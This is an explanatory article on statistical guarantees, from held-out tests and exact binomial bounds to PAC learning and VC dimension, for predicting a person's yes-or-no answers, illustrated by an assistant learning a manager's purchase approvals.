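# Prior-free statistical guarantees about a human's beliefs from randomly sampled queries

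## What is certified, and what makes a guarantee prior-free?

A prior-free statistical guarantee about a person is a bound on how often some rule will mispredict that person's answers, and it holds whatever the person believes. It requires no prior (a probability distribution over what the person might think) and no correct theory of how the person decides. It relies instead on choosing the questions at random, because probability theory limits how far a random sample can mislead. The ideas come from survey statistics and from computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. They matter to AI research because an AI system that acts for someone has to know what that person would approve. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, describes the aim as a system that predicts a human's answers to yes-or-no questions where its predictions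 are reliable and gathers more answers from the human where they are not.

A manager approves or refuses purchase requests, and last year's file contains 10,000 of them. An assistant draws 600 at random, asks the manager about each one and records her answers. It must then predict her answers to requests it has not asked about. Each request put to her is a *query*. The *query distribution* is the probability distribution from which queries are drawn, which here gives every request in the file an equal chance. A *predictor* is any rule, however obtained, that maps a query to a guess at her answer, such as a fitted formula, a language model or a colleague's hunch. Its *error rate* is the probability that it guesses wrong on a new query drawn from the query distribution. A predictor that would guess wrong on 300 of the 10,000 requests has an error rate of 3%. Finding the exact error rate would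 require asking the manager about every request in the file, so the assistant has to rely on a bound.

The assistant will often find its predictor by searching a *model class*, a set of candidate descriptions of the person. Suppose the file records ten yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether the price is under $500 and whether the vendor is on the approved list. One model class contains every rule that requires some of these facts to be true, requires others to be false and ignores the rest. Each fact can be treated in three ways, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) uses these rules, called conjunctions, as its introductory example.

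If the assistant uses 400 of its 600 answered queries to search the class, the other 200 can serve as *held-out queries*, which are randomly drawn queries whose answers were not used to build or choose the predictor. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes a test of this kind from his consulting years, for a predictor of whether a compound contained chlorine, given its mass spectrum. He randomly split 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for building the predictor and 5,000 for testing it. A decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra reached 95% accuracy. The questions were based on what chemists knew about chlorine, but the test would have been just as valid if the chemists had been wrong.

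A predictor's error rate depends on the distribution of queries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from a setting much like the manager's, in which an AI coding tool asks its users for approval. Users approve 97% of the prompts that request permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the tool submits. The rule "always guess approve" therefore has an error rate of about 3% on the prompts and 39% on the plans. The query distribution can also change once the assistant stops guessing and starts placing orders. It then has a *policy*, a possibly random rule by which an agent chooses actions, and a new policy can lead to kinds of requests that were not in last year's file.

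### Fitting a model of the person

One way to learn about the manager is to assume a theory of how she chooses and estimate its unknown parts. Economists do this under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share a starting point: people act to maximise an expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Since real choices look noisy, both fields add randomness, and they arrive at much the same formula. Let u be the amount by which the manager values approving a request over refusing it. Then

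P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the option that is better by her own standards. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never errs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this "Boltzmann-rational" chooser as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains AI models on people's comparisons of outputs.

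A Bayesian version puts a prior over possible reward functions, uses the formula to compute the probability of the observed choices under each one, and reports the posterior. Researchers can treat beliefs similarly. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models how observers jointly infer a person's goals, beliefs and plans from what the person does.

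This route is useful for predicting behaviour under conditions that the data don't cover. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so records of past purchases contain little evidence of how Danes would respond to a much lower tax. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated car buyers' preferences under the old tax and then simulated the market under other rates. It found that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax could raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off. A bound that holds only for the old query distribution could not have supported that conclusion.

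However, the conclusion depends on every assumption in the model, including some that data cannot check. Suppose the manager approves 88% of requests of a certain kind. The formula then gives βu ≈ 2. This fits a manager with u = 2 and β = 1, but it fits equally well one who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably (u = 4, β = 0.5). A prior will favour one of the two without any support from the data. More generally, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a difficulty that Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. The analyst must therefore add an assumption, for instance that one action has a known reward.

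Weaker assumptions about the person support only weaker conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent about whom the observer assumes only "no regret", roughly that its average shortfall against the best fixed way of acting shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can then recover only the agent's preferred action in each state. Bounds on the whole reward function require an assumption like the Boltzmann formula. The paper concedes that this formula does not account for humans' bounded rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to estimate its own rewards perfectly.

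*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The second result supports the approach, but calculating a bound from it requires knowing how wrong the human model is, and a posterior computed inside the model does not contain that information. Breiman made the general point that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly.

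### Treating the person as an unknown function

The other route treats the manager as a fixed function from queries to answers, unknown to the assistant, and does not describe how she decides. The only randomness is in which requests the assistant draws. Survey statisticians have long worked this way. The textbook chapter *Design-based Inference* treats the characteristics of a population as fixed numbers, with uncertainty coming only from which units are sampled.

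Suppose a file contains four requests, and the predictor is wrong on the fourth and right on the others, so its error rate is 1/4. The assistant samples two requests, with each of the six possible pairs equally likely. Three pairs include the fourth request and show an error rate of 1/2, while the other three show 0. The average over the six pairs is 1/4, the true error rate. The list of pairs also gives the exact chance that a sample overestimates or underestimates the error rate. This calculation relies on the draw being fair and assumes nothing about the manager's reasons, so it holds whether she is rational, superstitious or following a rule she has never put into words.

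Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, apply the same idea to economics. They ask how many purchases an analyst must observe before a consumer's apparent rationality is informative. They hold the consumer's choice function fixed and draw prices and incomes at random. Their one assumption about the consumer is that demand changes smoothly with prices, at no more than a rate the analyst knows. This lets them conclude that any function fitting enough of the observed purchases is close to the true one. A bound on the error rate of one predictor, tested on held-out queries, doesn't require this smoothness assumption.

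The manager doesn't have to be perfectly consistent either. Her answer to the same request can vary from day to day, because each draw is a request paired with the answer she gave, and the bound applies to these pairs as long as they are independent and come from the same distribution.

The assistant can also combine the two routes by fitting a Boltzmann model to 400 answers and testing its predictions on the other 200. The resulting bound holds even if the manager is nothing like a Boltzmann chooser, because it applies only to the model's predictions. The bound doesn't guarantee that the fitted values of u and β are accurate.

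### What the sampling has to supply

A prior-free guarantee still requires assumptions, but they are about how the assistant collects the manager's answers rather than about her mind. The assistant therefore has more control over whether they hold.

The queries have to be drawn at random from a list that covers every case the guarantee is about. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* posted more than 10 million ballots to American addresses taken from car registrations and telephone books, and over 2 million people replied. The poll gave Alf Landon 55% of the presidential vote, but he received 37%. According to *Design-based Inference*, people with neither a car nor a telephone overwhelmingly supported Roosevelt, and differences in who chose to reply seem to have added to the error. An assistant that samples only the requests the manager settled by email makes the same mistake on a smaller scale,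 and sampling more of those requests will not correct it.

The query distribution must also stay the same between the test and the use. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Statisticians often call methods of this kind "distribution-free", meaning that the data may follow any distribution. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) corrects the misreading that the guarantees also hold when that distribution shifts. The data must usually be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint distribution. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists drift and correlation over time among the ways real data violate this condition.

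People can violate it just by getting tired. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the manager answers 600 requests at one sitting, the assistant may accurately learn how she decides when tired. Putting the requests in random order spreads the fatigue evenly over the sample, but the sample still won't represent the decisions she makes when fresh.

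Finally, the assistant must be able to observe the answers. Suppose the manager ignores a tenth of the requests and the predictor errs on 2% of those she answers. Its error rate over all the requests could be anything from 1.8%, if it is right about every ignored request, to 11.8%, if it is wrong about every one. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why she ignored the others. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, an article on sample surveys, gives this as a main reason to prefer Bayesian models, since nonresponse and wrongly recorded answers generally require a model of some kind. That criticism is fair. The article also objects that design-based intervals are unreliable in small samples. This is true of the textbook approximation it examines, but exact bounds exist for a simple count of errors.

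### The next answer, the pattern of answers and the belief

The claim that the assistant "knows what the manager thinks" could be about her next answer, her whole pattern of answers, or the belief behind them, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

*Conformal prediction* turns any predictor of the next answer into one that outputs a set of answers containing the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a purchase request, the set might be "approve" alone or "approve or refuse". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this holds for exchangeable data even if the predictor is very poor and the sample small, though a poor predictor will tend to produce sets too large to be useful. The 90% is an average over samples and requests, so it isn't guaranteed for each kind of purchase.

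A *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct", is about the pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner finds a rule whose error rate is at most ε. The basic theory makes a substantial assumption about the person, that their true rule belongs to the model class. *Agnostic learning* drops this assumption and guarantees only an error rate close to that of the best rule in the class.

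Even then, the guarantee covers the pattern only approximately. An error rate of 1% on the manager's file means the predictor is wrong on 100 requests, which could be the 100 most expensive. Arbital objects that PAC bounds are too weak for high-stakes settings, where new cases may not resemble the training data and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe.

Neither kind of guarantee certifies what the person believes. Even the definition of learning a utility function from random samples in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014) requires only that the learner output the bundles of goods the person would buy. A manager who refuses every order from one vendor may believe that the vendor is close to bankruptcy, or may dislike its salesman, and a predictor that guesses "refuse" is right in both cases. Of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, 910 failed to stop the dangerous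 command. A predictor that guessed "approve" for all of them would have been wrong about 13.6% of them, but its accuracy would have been poor evidence that the other 910 thought the command was safe.

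## What can held-out questions prove about a predictor of someone's answers?

Suppose the assistant sets aside 300 of its 600 answered requests, builds a predictor from the other 300, and only then compares the predictor's guesses with the answers it set aside. If it finds 6 mistakes, the observed error rate is 2%. The true error rate over the whole file may be higher, because the held-out sample may contain unusually few of the requests the predictor gets wrong. A held-out test gives an upper bound on the true rate and limits how often such bounds will be wrong.

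### From a count of mistakes to a bound

Let p be the predictor's unknown error rate. The held-out queries are independent draws from the query distribution, and the predictor was final before the assistant looked at their answers, so each query produces a mistake with probability p. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares this to flipping a biased coin. The number of mistakes in n queries follows the binomial distribution:

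P(k mistakes) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. The manager's beliefs affect this formula only through p. If the assistant never draws the same request twice, the count varies slightly less than this, and the bounds below are slightly cautious.

The simplest case is a predictor that makes no mistakes. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls quickly as p grows. With 300 queries it is 4.9% at p = 1% and only 0.2% at p = 2%. Let δ be the risk of a wrong bound that the assistant will accept. Setting (1 − p)^n = δ gives

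p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 5% and n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. Because ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the bound at 95% confidence is always close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. If none of 1,500 patients had a particular reaction, its risk is at most about 1 in 500, with 95% confidence.

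If the predictor makes mistakes, the assistant can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. For k mistakes, this is the largest error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would still have probability at least δ. For 6 mistakes in 300 queries and δ = 0.05, it is 3.9%. A predictor with that error rate makes about 12 mistakes in 300 queries on average, and makes 6 or fewer only one time in twenty.

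For any true p, the bound falls below p only when the observed count of mistakes is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower is less than δ. All such counts together also have probability less than δ, so the bound is wrong with probability less than δ. Langford calls the bound essentially perfectly tight because, for predictors with a large enough error rate, it fails almost exactly a fraction δ of the time.

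Many researchers instead treat the number of mistakes as normally distributed. For 6 mistakes in 300 questions, this gives a bound of 3.3%, which is too low, and for no mistakes it gives 0% however small the sample. Langford recommends abandoning the practice, since a computer can easily calculate the exact bound.

A formula simple enough to use by hand comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

P(p ≥ k/n + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

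Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 300 queries and δ = 5%, the margin is 7.1 percentage points, so 6 mistakes give a bound of 9.1%. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the fact that the exact upper bound is never larger than Hoeffding's. The two bounds are far apart here because Hoeffding's margin must also cover error rates near 50%, where counts vary most. However, the assistant can calculate Hoeffding's margin before asking any questions, so it is useful for planning. It also applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the loss from a mistake as a share of the largest possible loss.

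| Margin or bound | Queries for this margin above the observed rate (Hoeffding, 95%) | The same at 99% | Queries for this bound if there are no mistakes (exact, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 231 | 29 |
| 5 points | 600 | 922 | 59 |
| 2.5 points | 2,397 | 3,685 | 119 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | 23,026 | 299 |

Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many queries, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. A one-point margin would take more queries than the manager's file contains, but if the predictor makes no mistakes on 299 randomly sampled queries, we can bound its error rate at 1% with 95% confidence.

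The assistant also cannot learn from held-out answers. Langford points out that for some combinations of learning method and problem, training on those extra examples would cut the error rate from 50% to zero.

### Why the model of the person can be wrong

These calculations do not depend on how the assistant built its predictor, so the bound holds even if the assistant's theory of the manager is wrong. A wrong theory leads to more mistakes on held-out requests, which raise the bound. In Langford's setting, the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

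The sample sizes in the table depend only on the margin and the confidence level. Gauthier and colleagues derive sample sizes for consumers that also depend on their smoothness assumption, and they concede that the rate that assumption requires may be hard to determine in practice.

A held-out test does not show whether a better predictor exists or whether more answers would help the assistant find one. Langford notes that answering "Can learning occur for my problem?" requires further assumptions.

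### Picking the best of several predictors

Suppose the assistant builds 20 predictors, tests them all on the same 300 requests and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. That predictor may be the best of the 20 or may just have been lucky on these requests. Each predictor's bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If each had exactly that chance, independently of the others, the probability that at least one bound is wrong would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

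The standard fix uses the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The assistant allows each predictor's bound a 5%/20 = 0.25% chance of failing. All 20 bounds then hold with probability at least 95%, so the assistant can pick a predictor by any method and its bound is still valid. For 6 mistakes in 300, the bound rises from 3.9% to 5.5%.

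The number of queries needed grows slowly with the number of predictors. A five-point Hoeffding margin takes 1,199 queries for 20 predictors and 3,363 for a million, so the same argument can cover a whole model class. The assistant can also divide the risk unequally, giving a favourite predictor a larger share, as long as it sets the shares before seeing the answers.

Alternatively, the assistant can choose a winner using 150 of the requests and test only that predictor on the other 150. If it makes no mistakes in that test, the bound is 2.0%. Testing all 20 predictors on all 300 requests with the union bound also gives 2.0% for a winner with no mistakes. With more than 20 predictors, splitting the sample gives a smaller bound for such a winner, but the assistant has fewer answers for choosing it.

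Some choices need no correction. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, study an AI model that labels data itself when its uncertainty is low and leaves the rest to an expert. In the purchasing example, the assistant would decide requests below some uncertainty threshold and ask the manager about the others. Raising the threshold can only add mistakes, so the assistant can start with the lowest threshold and work upwards until the bound on its mistakes exceeds its target. It will choose too high a threshold only if the bound is wrong at the lowest threshold where its true rate of mistakes exceeds the target. The risk of this is at most 5%, however many thresholds it tries.

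### Reusing the held-out answers

The union bound covers a list of predictors that the assistant could have written down before the test. It no longer applies in this simple form if the assistant uses one predictor's score to design the next.

In an extreme case, the assistant can see the 300 held-out requests but not the answers, and can submit as many predictors as it likes for scoring. It submits one predictor, changes the guess on a single request, and submits again. The new guess is right if the number of mistakes falls and wrong if it rises. By doing this for each request, the assistant learns all 300 answers in 301 submissions. It can then get a perfect score with a nearly useless predictor, one that repeats those answers and guesses at random on every other request.

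Analysts can do something similar without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of tuning a model's settings against held-out data and entering machine-learning competitions that score many submissions on the same test set.

The most direct repair is to draw new held-out queries for each predictor. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total needed for T predictors and a margin of ε in either direction as

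T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

For 20 predictors, a five-point margin and 95% confidence, this comes to 26,739 queries, over two and a half times the size of the manager's file.

Restricting what the assistant learns from each test reduces the number of queries needed. Dwork and colleagues observe that if the feedback fits into b bits, it can have at most 2^b different values, so the union bound only has to cover the predictors those values could lead to. If the assistant learns only whether each predictor passed or failed, it could submit any of about a million predictors over 20 rounds, depending on the results, and a five-point margin takes 3,372 queries. If it also stops at the first pass, 1,199 queries are enough, because every earlier result must have been a fail and the assistant could therefore have listed its 20 predictors in advance.

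Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a predictor's score on training data with its score on held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they are far apart, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. The number of predictors it can check can grow exponentially with the number of held-out queries, provided that few predictors overfit.

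The theorem is less helpful at the manager's scale. For 20 predictors, a five-point tolerance, 95% confidence and a budget of one, its constants require about 4.5 million held-out queries. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Drawing new queries for every predictor would take far fewer than 4.5 million in total.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the assistant wants to show that its error rate is at most 5%, and checks the exact bound after every answer. It can stop after 59 queries with no mistakes, after 93 with one, or after 124 with two. If the true error rate is just above 5%, the chance of stopping at 59 is about 4.8%, and the chance of having stopped rises to 7.5% by 93 and 9.3% by 124. Each check on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing, but repeated checks give the assistant more chances to pass by luck.

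An assistant that never gives up will almost always succeed eventually. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes this point about p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Under typical conditions, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 0.05 is certain to report an effect, even if there is none.

Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured the problem for questions about preferences. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has randomised. They simulated respondents who ignored the attributes, and ran a conventional test after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The test's nominal error rate was 5%, but it found a nonexistent effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

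One solution is to fix the number of queries in advance and wait for all the answers. Another is to use a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the intervals contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that such intervals remain valid under any stopping rule, so the assistant can check them after every answer and stop at any point.

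Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a simple version due to the statistician Herbert Robbins. After n queries and k mistakes, the interval contains every p for which

(n + 1) × P(k mistakes) > δ,

where the probability is the binomial one for that p. A gambling argument explains why this works. When p is the true error rate, 1 / [(n + 1) × P(k mistakes)] behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that such a gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes the true p only if the fortune reaches 1/δ, which is $20 when δ = 5%.

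With no mistakes in 300, the upper end of this interval is 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the exact bound at a fixed sample size. With 6 mistakes, it is 6.6%, compared with 3.9%. The interval gives a looser bound at any given sample size, but it lets the assistant stop early, so the assistant may need fewer queries overall. In Molitor and colleagues' simulations, a related method kept false positives below 5% and often saved more than a quarter of the planned sample.

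### Queries that someone selected

The assistant may prefer to ask about requests it finds difficult, since it is likely to learn most from those answers. But its error rate on difficult requests can be very different from its error rate on the whole file. The same problem arises if the manager picks which requests to discuss.

If the assistant selects queries at random with unequal but known probabilities, it can correct for the selection. Suppose it draws 1,000 requests at random and has doubts about 200 of them. It asks the manager about all 200 and about each of the other 800 with probability 0.1, which adds about 80 more. It finds 30 mistakes among the doubtful requests and one among the rest. The raw error rate is 31 out of 280, or 11%. The assistant then counts each mistake as 1 divided by the probability of asking about that request. This gives 30/1 + 1/0.1 = 40 mistakes per 1,000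 requests, an estimated error rate of 4%.

Candès and colleagues use this weighting in their labelling method. The estimate is right on average because a request with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when the assistant selects it. But the estimate also varies more, since selecting a single mistake among the easy requests moves it by a percentage point. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 draws grows from 3.9 points to 39. Candès and colleagues therefore favour confidence intervals that adapt to the variability in the data.

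The correction is impossible if some requests had no chance of selection, or if nobody knows what the chances were. The assistant can still learn from such answers, but it needs a new random sample to test what it has learned.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence level describes the success rate of the procedure that produced the bound. Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that if researchers repeated a study many times under the same fixed plan, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Here, repeating the study would mean drawing another 300 requests, testing the same predictor and calculating a new bound. At least 95% of these bounds would be correct, whatever the manager believes. The procedure does not reveal whether any particular bound is correct.

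A 95% bound of 5% on a predictor's error rate doesn't imply a 95% chance that its error rate is at most 5%. Suppose a company builds predictors for 1,000 managers. Ten of the predictors have an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 990 have an error rate of 6%. The company tests each predictor on 59 queries and certifies an error rate of at most 5% if it makes no mistakes.

About 7 of the 10 good predictors will pass. Each of the others has a 2.6% chance of passing, but there are so many of them that about 26 will pass too. The procedure produces a wrong bound for about 2.6% of the managers, well within its 5% limit, but about 26 of the 33 certificates are false.

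To calculate the probability that a particular certificate is true, the company would need a prior on how common good predictors are. An analyst who assumes a prior can state a probability for this particular manager. If the prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, no mistakes in 300 queries gives a 95% probability that the error rate is below 0.990%. This is close to the exact bound of 0.994%, but it would change if the analyst chose a different prior.

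## What remains of the guarantee when the model of the person is wrong?

A held-out test measures how well an existing predictor performs. Before asking any questions, the assistant may want a guarantee that whichever rule in a model class best fits the manager's answers will also predict well. How strong a guarantee PAC learning can provide depends on whether any rule in the class describes the manager correctly.

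### When the right description is in the class

In the easy case, which learning theorists call *realizable*, some rule in the class gives the manager's answer to every query. The assistant picks any rule that agrees with all the answers it has collected. The true rule always does, but the assistant may pick a bad rule that agrees with them by luck.

A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with n random answers with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If the class contains |H| rules, the union bound puts the chance that any bad rule survives at |H|e^(−εn) or less. This is at most δ when

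n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the assistant needs 199 queries. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 59,049 conjunctions, and with 95% confidence, any conjunction that fits all of 400 answers has an error rate of at most 3.5%.

This calculation doesn't use the assumption that the class contains the manager's actual rule, so the 3.5% bound holds even if the manager decides in some entirely different way. The assumption only ensures that the assistant will find a rule that fits every answer. If the assumption is false, the assistant may find no such rule for the bound to apply to.

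### When it may not be

Suppose the manager approves any request that is under $500 or comes from a vendor on the approved list. A conjunction can require both conditions or one particular condition, but it can't express "or". It also can't match an inconsistent manager, because no rule can match answers that vary from day to day.

Agnostic learning handles both cases by lowering the target. The assistant picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and the guarantee compares that rule with the best one in the class. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed and true error rates differ by more than ε, in either direction, to 2e^(−2nε²). The union bound multiplies this by |H|, so all the observed rates are within ε of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

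n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The winner's true error rate is then at most ε above its observed rate. Its observed rate is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, because the winner made the fewest mistakes. The best rule's observed rate is at most ε above its true rate. The winner's true error rate is therefore at most 2ε above the best rule's.

For 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 2,120 queries and guarantees an excess of at most 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to five points takes 8,478 queries, most of the manager's file. With 400 answers, the limit is 23 points. The realizable case needs far fewer queries because some candidate rule makes no mistakes, so a single mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with a 5% error rate soon makes one. Telling a 20% error rate from a 25% one takes many more queries because both rules make mistakes and their error counts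 vary by chance.

The best rule in the class may predict badly. Suppose that half the requests in the file are cheap and from a listed vendor, 20% are cheap and from an unlisted one, 20% are expensive and from a listed one, and 10% are expensive and from an unlisted one. The manager refuses only the last group. If the other eight facts are unrelated to price and vendor, the best conjunction is the one with no requirements, "approve everything". It is wrong on 10% of requests and never predicts a refusal. More data will bring the assistant closer to this rule, but not to a better one.

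Changing the class can help. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 139 queries at ε = 0.05, so the assistant could also include every rule that joins its conditions with "or". The class would then contain the manager's actual rule. The assistant could broaden the class further, but the formula gives no finite number of queries once the class is infinite.

### How flexible is a theory of choice?

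Many natural classes are infinite. For example, "approve anything below some price limit" contains a different rule for every limit. But a price limit can split 100 differently priced requests in only 101 ways, so on this sample the class behaves like 101 rules. The union bound can use the number of splits instead of the number of rules, although the proof takes more care.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how fast the number of patterns grows. It is the largest number of yes-or-no queries for which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers. For price limits it is 1. A limit can fit either answer to a single request, but with requests at $300 and $600, no limit approves the second and refuses the first. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of patterns on n queries grows no faster than a polynomial in n. A realizable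 learner then needs a sample of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

and an agnostic learner needs roughly the same with ε² in place of ε.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every person and every query distribution. Suppose the assistant asks n questions. The class can fit every pattern of answers to some set of 2n queries, so let the query distribution be uniform over that set. After n questions, at least half the set is still unseen, and the class allows any answers to the unseen queries. If the person's answers are fair coin flips, the assistant will be wrong on half of the unseen queries on average, so its expected error rate is at least 25%.

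Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, show that a model has infinite VC dimension if it assumes only that a person ranks all options completely and consistently. This is because any set of answers fits some ranking when every query offers two options that appear in no other query.

Their main results concern three theories of choice under uncertainty. A person chooses between two prospects, each of which pays a given amount of money in each possible state of the world. In all three theories, the person cares only about the money, and the analyst has to learn the person's beliefs.

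- Under *expected utility*, the person assigns one probability to each state and picks the prospect with the higher average payoff.
- Under *Choquet expected utility*, the person gives a weight to every set of states, and these weights need not add up as probabilities do.
- Under *max–min expected utility*, the person has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and judges each prospect by its lowest average payoff among them.

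Economists developed the last two because of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. In one version, an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would refuse to bet a dollar on either colour at even odds. No single probability explains both refusals, because if red is less than 50% likely, black is more than 50% likely. A Choquet chooser can refuse both bets by giving each colour a weight of 0.4. A max–min chooser who thinks the chance of red is somewhere between 40% and 60% refuses both because each has a worst-case average loss of 20 cents.

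This freedom makes the theories harder to refute and to learn. Basu and Echenique describe a sceptical journal editor who suspects that a theorist has picked questions for which the theory could explain any set of answers. The editor can rule this out only when the number of questions exceeds the theory's VC dimension.

| Theory | VC dimension | Choices needed with 10 states | With 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
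| Expected utility | Grows linearly with the number of states | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet expected utility | Grows exponentially | More than 250 | More than 180,000 |
| Max–min expected utility | Infinite with three or more states | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The Choquet figures come from bets on the 252 events that contain exactly five of ten states. Each bet wins 50 cents if its event happens and loses 50 cents otherwise. None of these events contains another, so under Choquet theory the person's weight on each can be above or below one half regardless of the others. A Choquet chooser could therefore give any pattern of answers to the 252 questions, whereas an expected-utility chooser is constrained because the probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to one.

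Max–min choosers are even less restricted. They must accept any prospect that cannot lose, and if they would accept each of two prospects over getting nothing, they must also accept any mixture of the two. Almost nothing else limits what they accept. With three or more states, the analyst can arrange any number of prospects along a curve so that none is a mixture of the others. For every subset of these prospects, some max–min chooser accepts exactly that subset, so the VC dimension is infinite. With two states, no such arrangement is possible, and the VC dimension is only 2.

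The table's sample sizes are for the editor's purpose, and predicting well takes more choices. With 10 states and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula above gives about 260 choices for expected utility and at least 5,100 for Choquet, leaving out a constant factor.

Extra assumptions can lower these numbers. Basu and Echenique note that capping the number of extreme distributions a max–min chooser can consider makes the VC dimension finite. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study choices between plans that pay out over T periods. If the analyst assumes only that the person gives later payoffs less weight, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If the weights must follow one of economists' three standard discounting formulas, it grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from 10 periods to 1,000 then multiplies the VC dimension by about three, compared with about 100 under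 the looser assumption.

Assuming a theory of the person's preferences reduces the number of queries by ruling out people who don't fit it, and the manager may be one of them. Chase and Prasad acknowledge that real subjects are unlikely to calculate with private discount parameters, though they add that such parameters often describe behaviour accurately. Both papers prove their learning guarantees for a person whose preferences belong to the assumed theory. For anyone else, the assistant must use the agnostic guarantee, which needs more queries and ensures only that its predictions will be close to as accurate as those of the best discounting formula, even if that formula fits the person badly.

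### A good predictor from a class that cannot be learned

A max–min model can still be useful for predicting the manager. The assistant can fit one to some of her choices and test it on held-out queries, like any other predictor. The infinite VC dimension doesn't affect the resulting bound, because the test evaluates a single rule that was fixed beforehand.

The negative result means that no sample size chosen in advance will suffice for every max–min chooser and every query distribution. It rests on the worst case, a person whose answers to unseen queries are unrelated to the answers already given. The manager's file may be far from that worst case. The assistant finds out by testing, and if the test fails, it has wasted some of her time.

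A finite VC dimension also doesn't ensure a good predictor. The class of price limits is about as easy to learn as a class can be, but the best price limit may still predict a manager poorly if she cares mostly about vendors. The VC dimension is therefore useful for deciding how many questions to ask and which theories to try, while the held-out test certifies the result.

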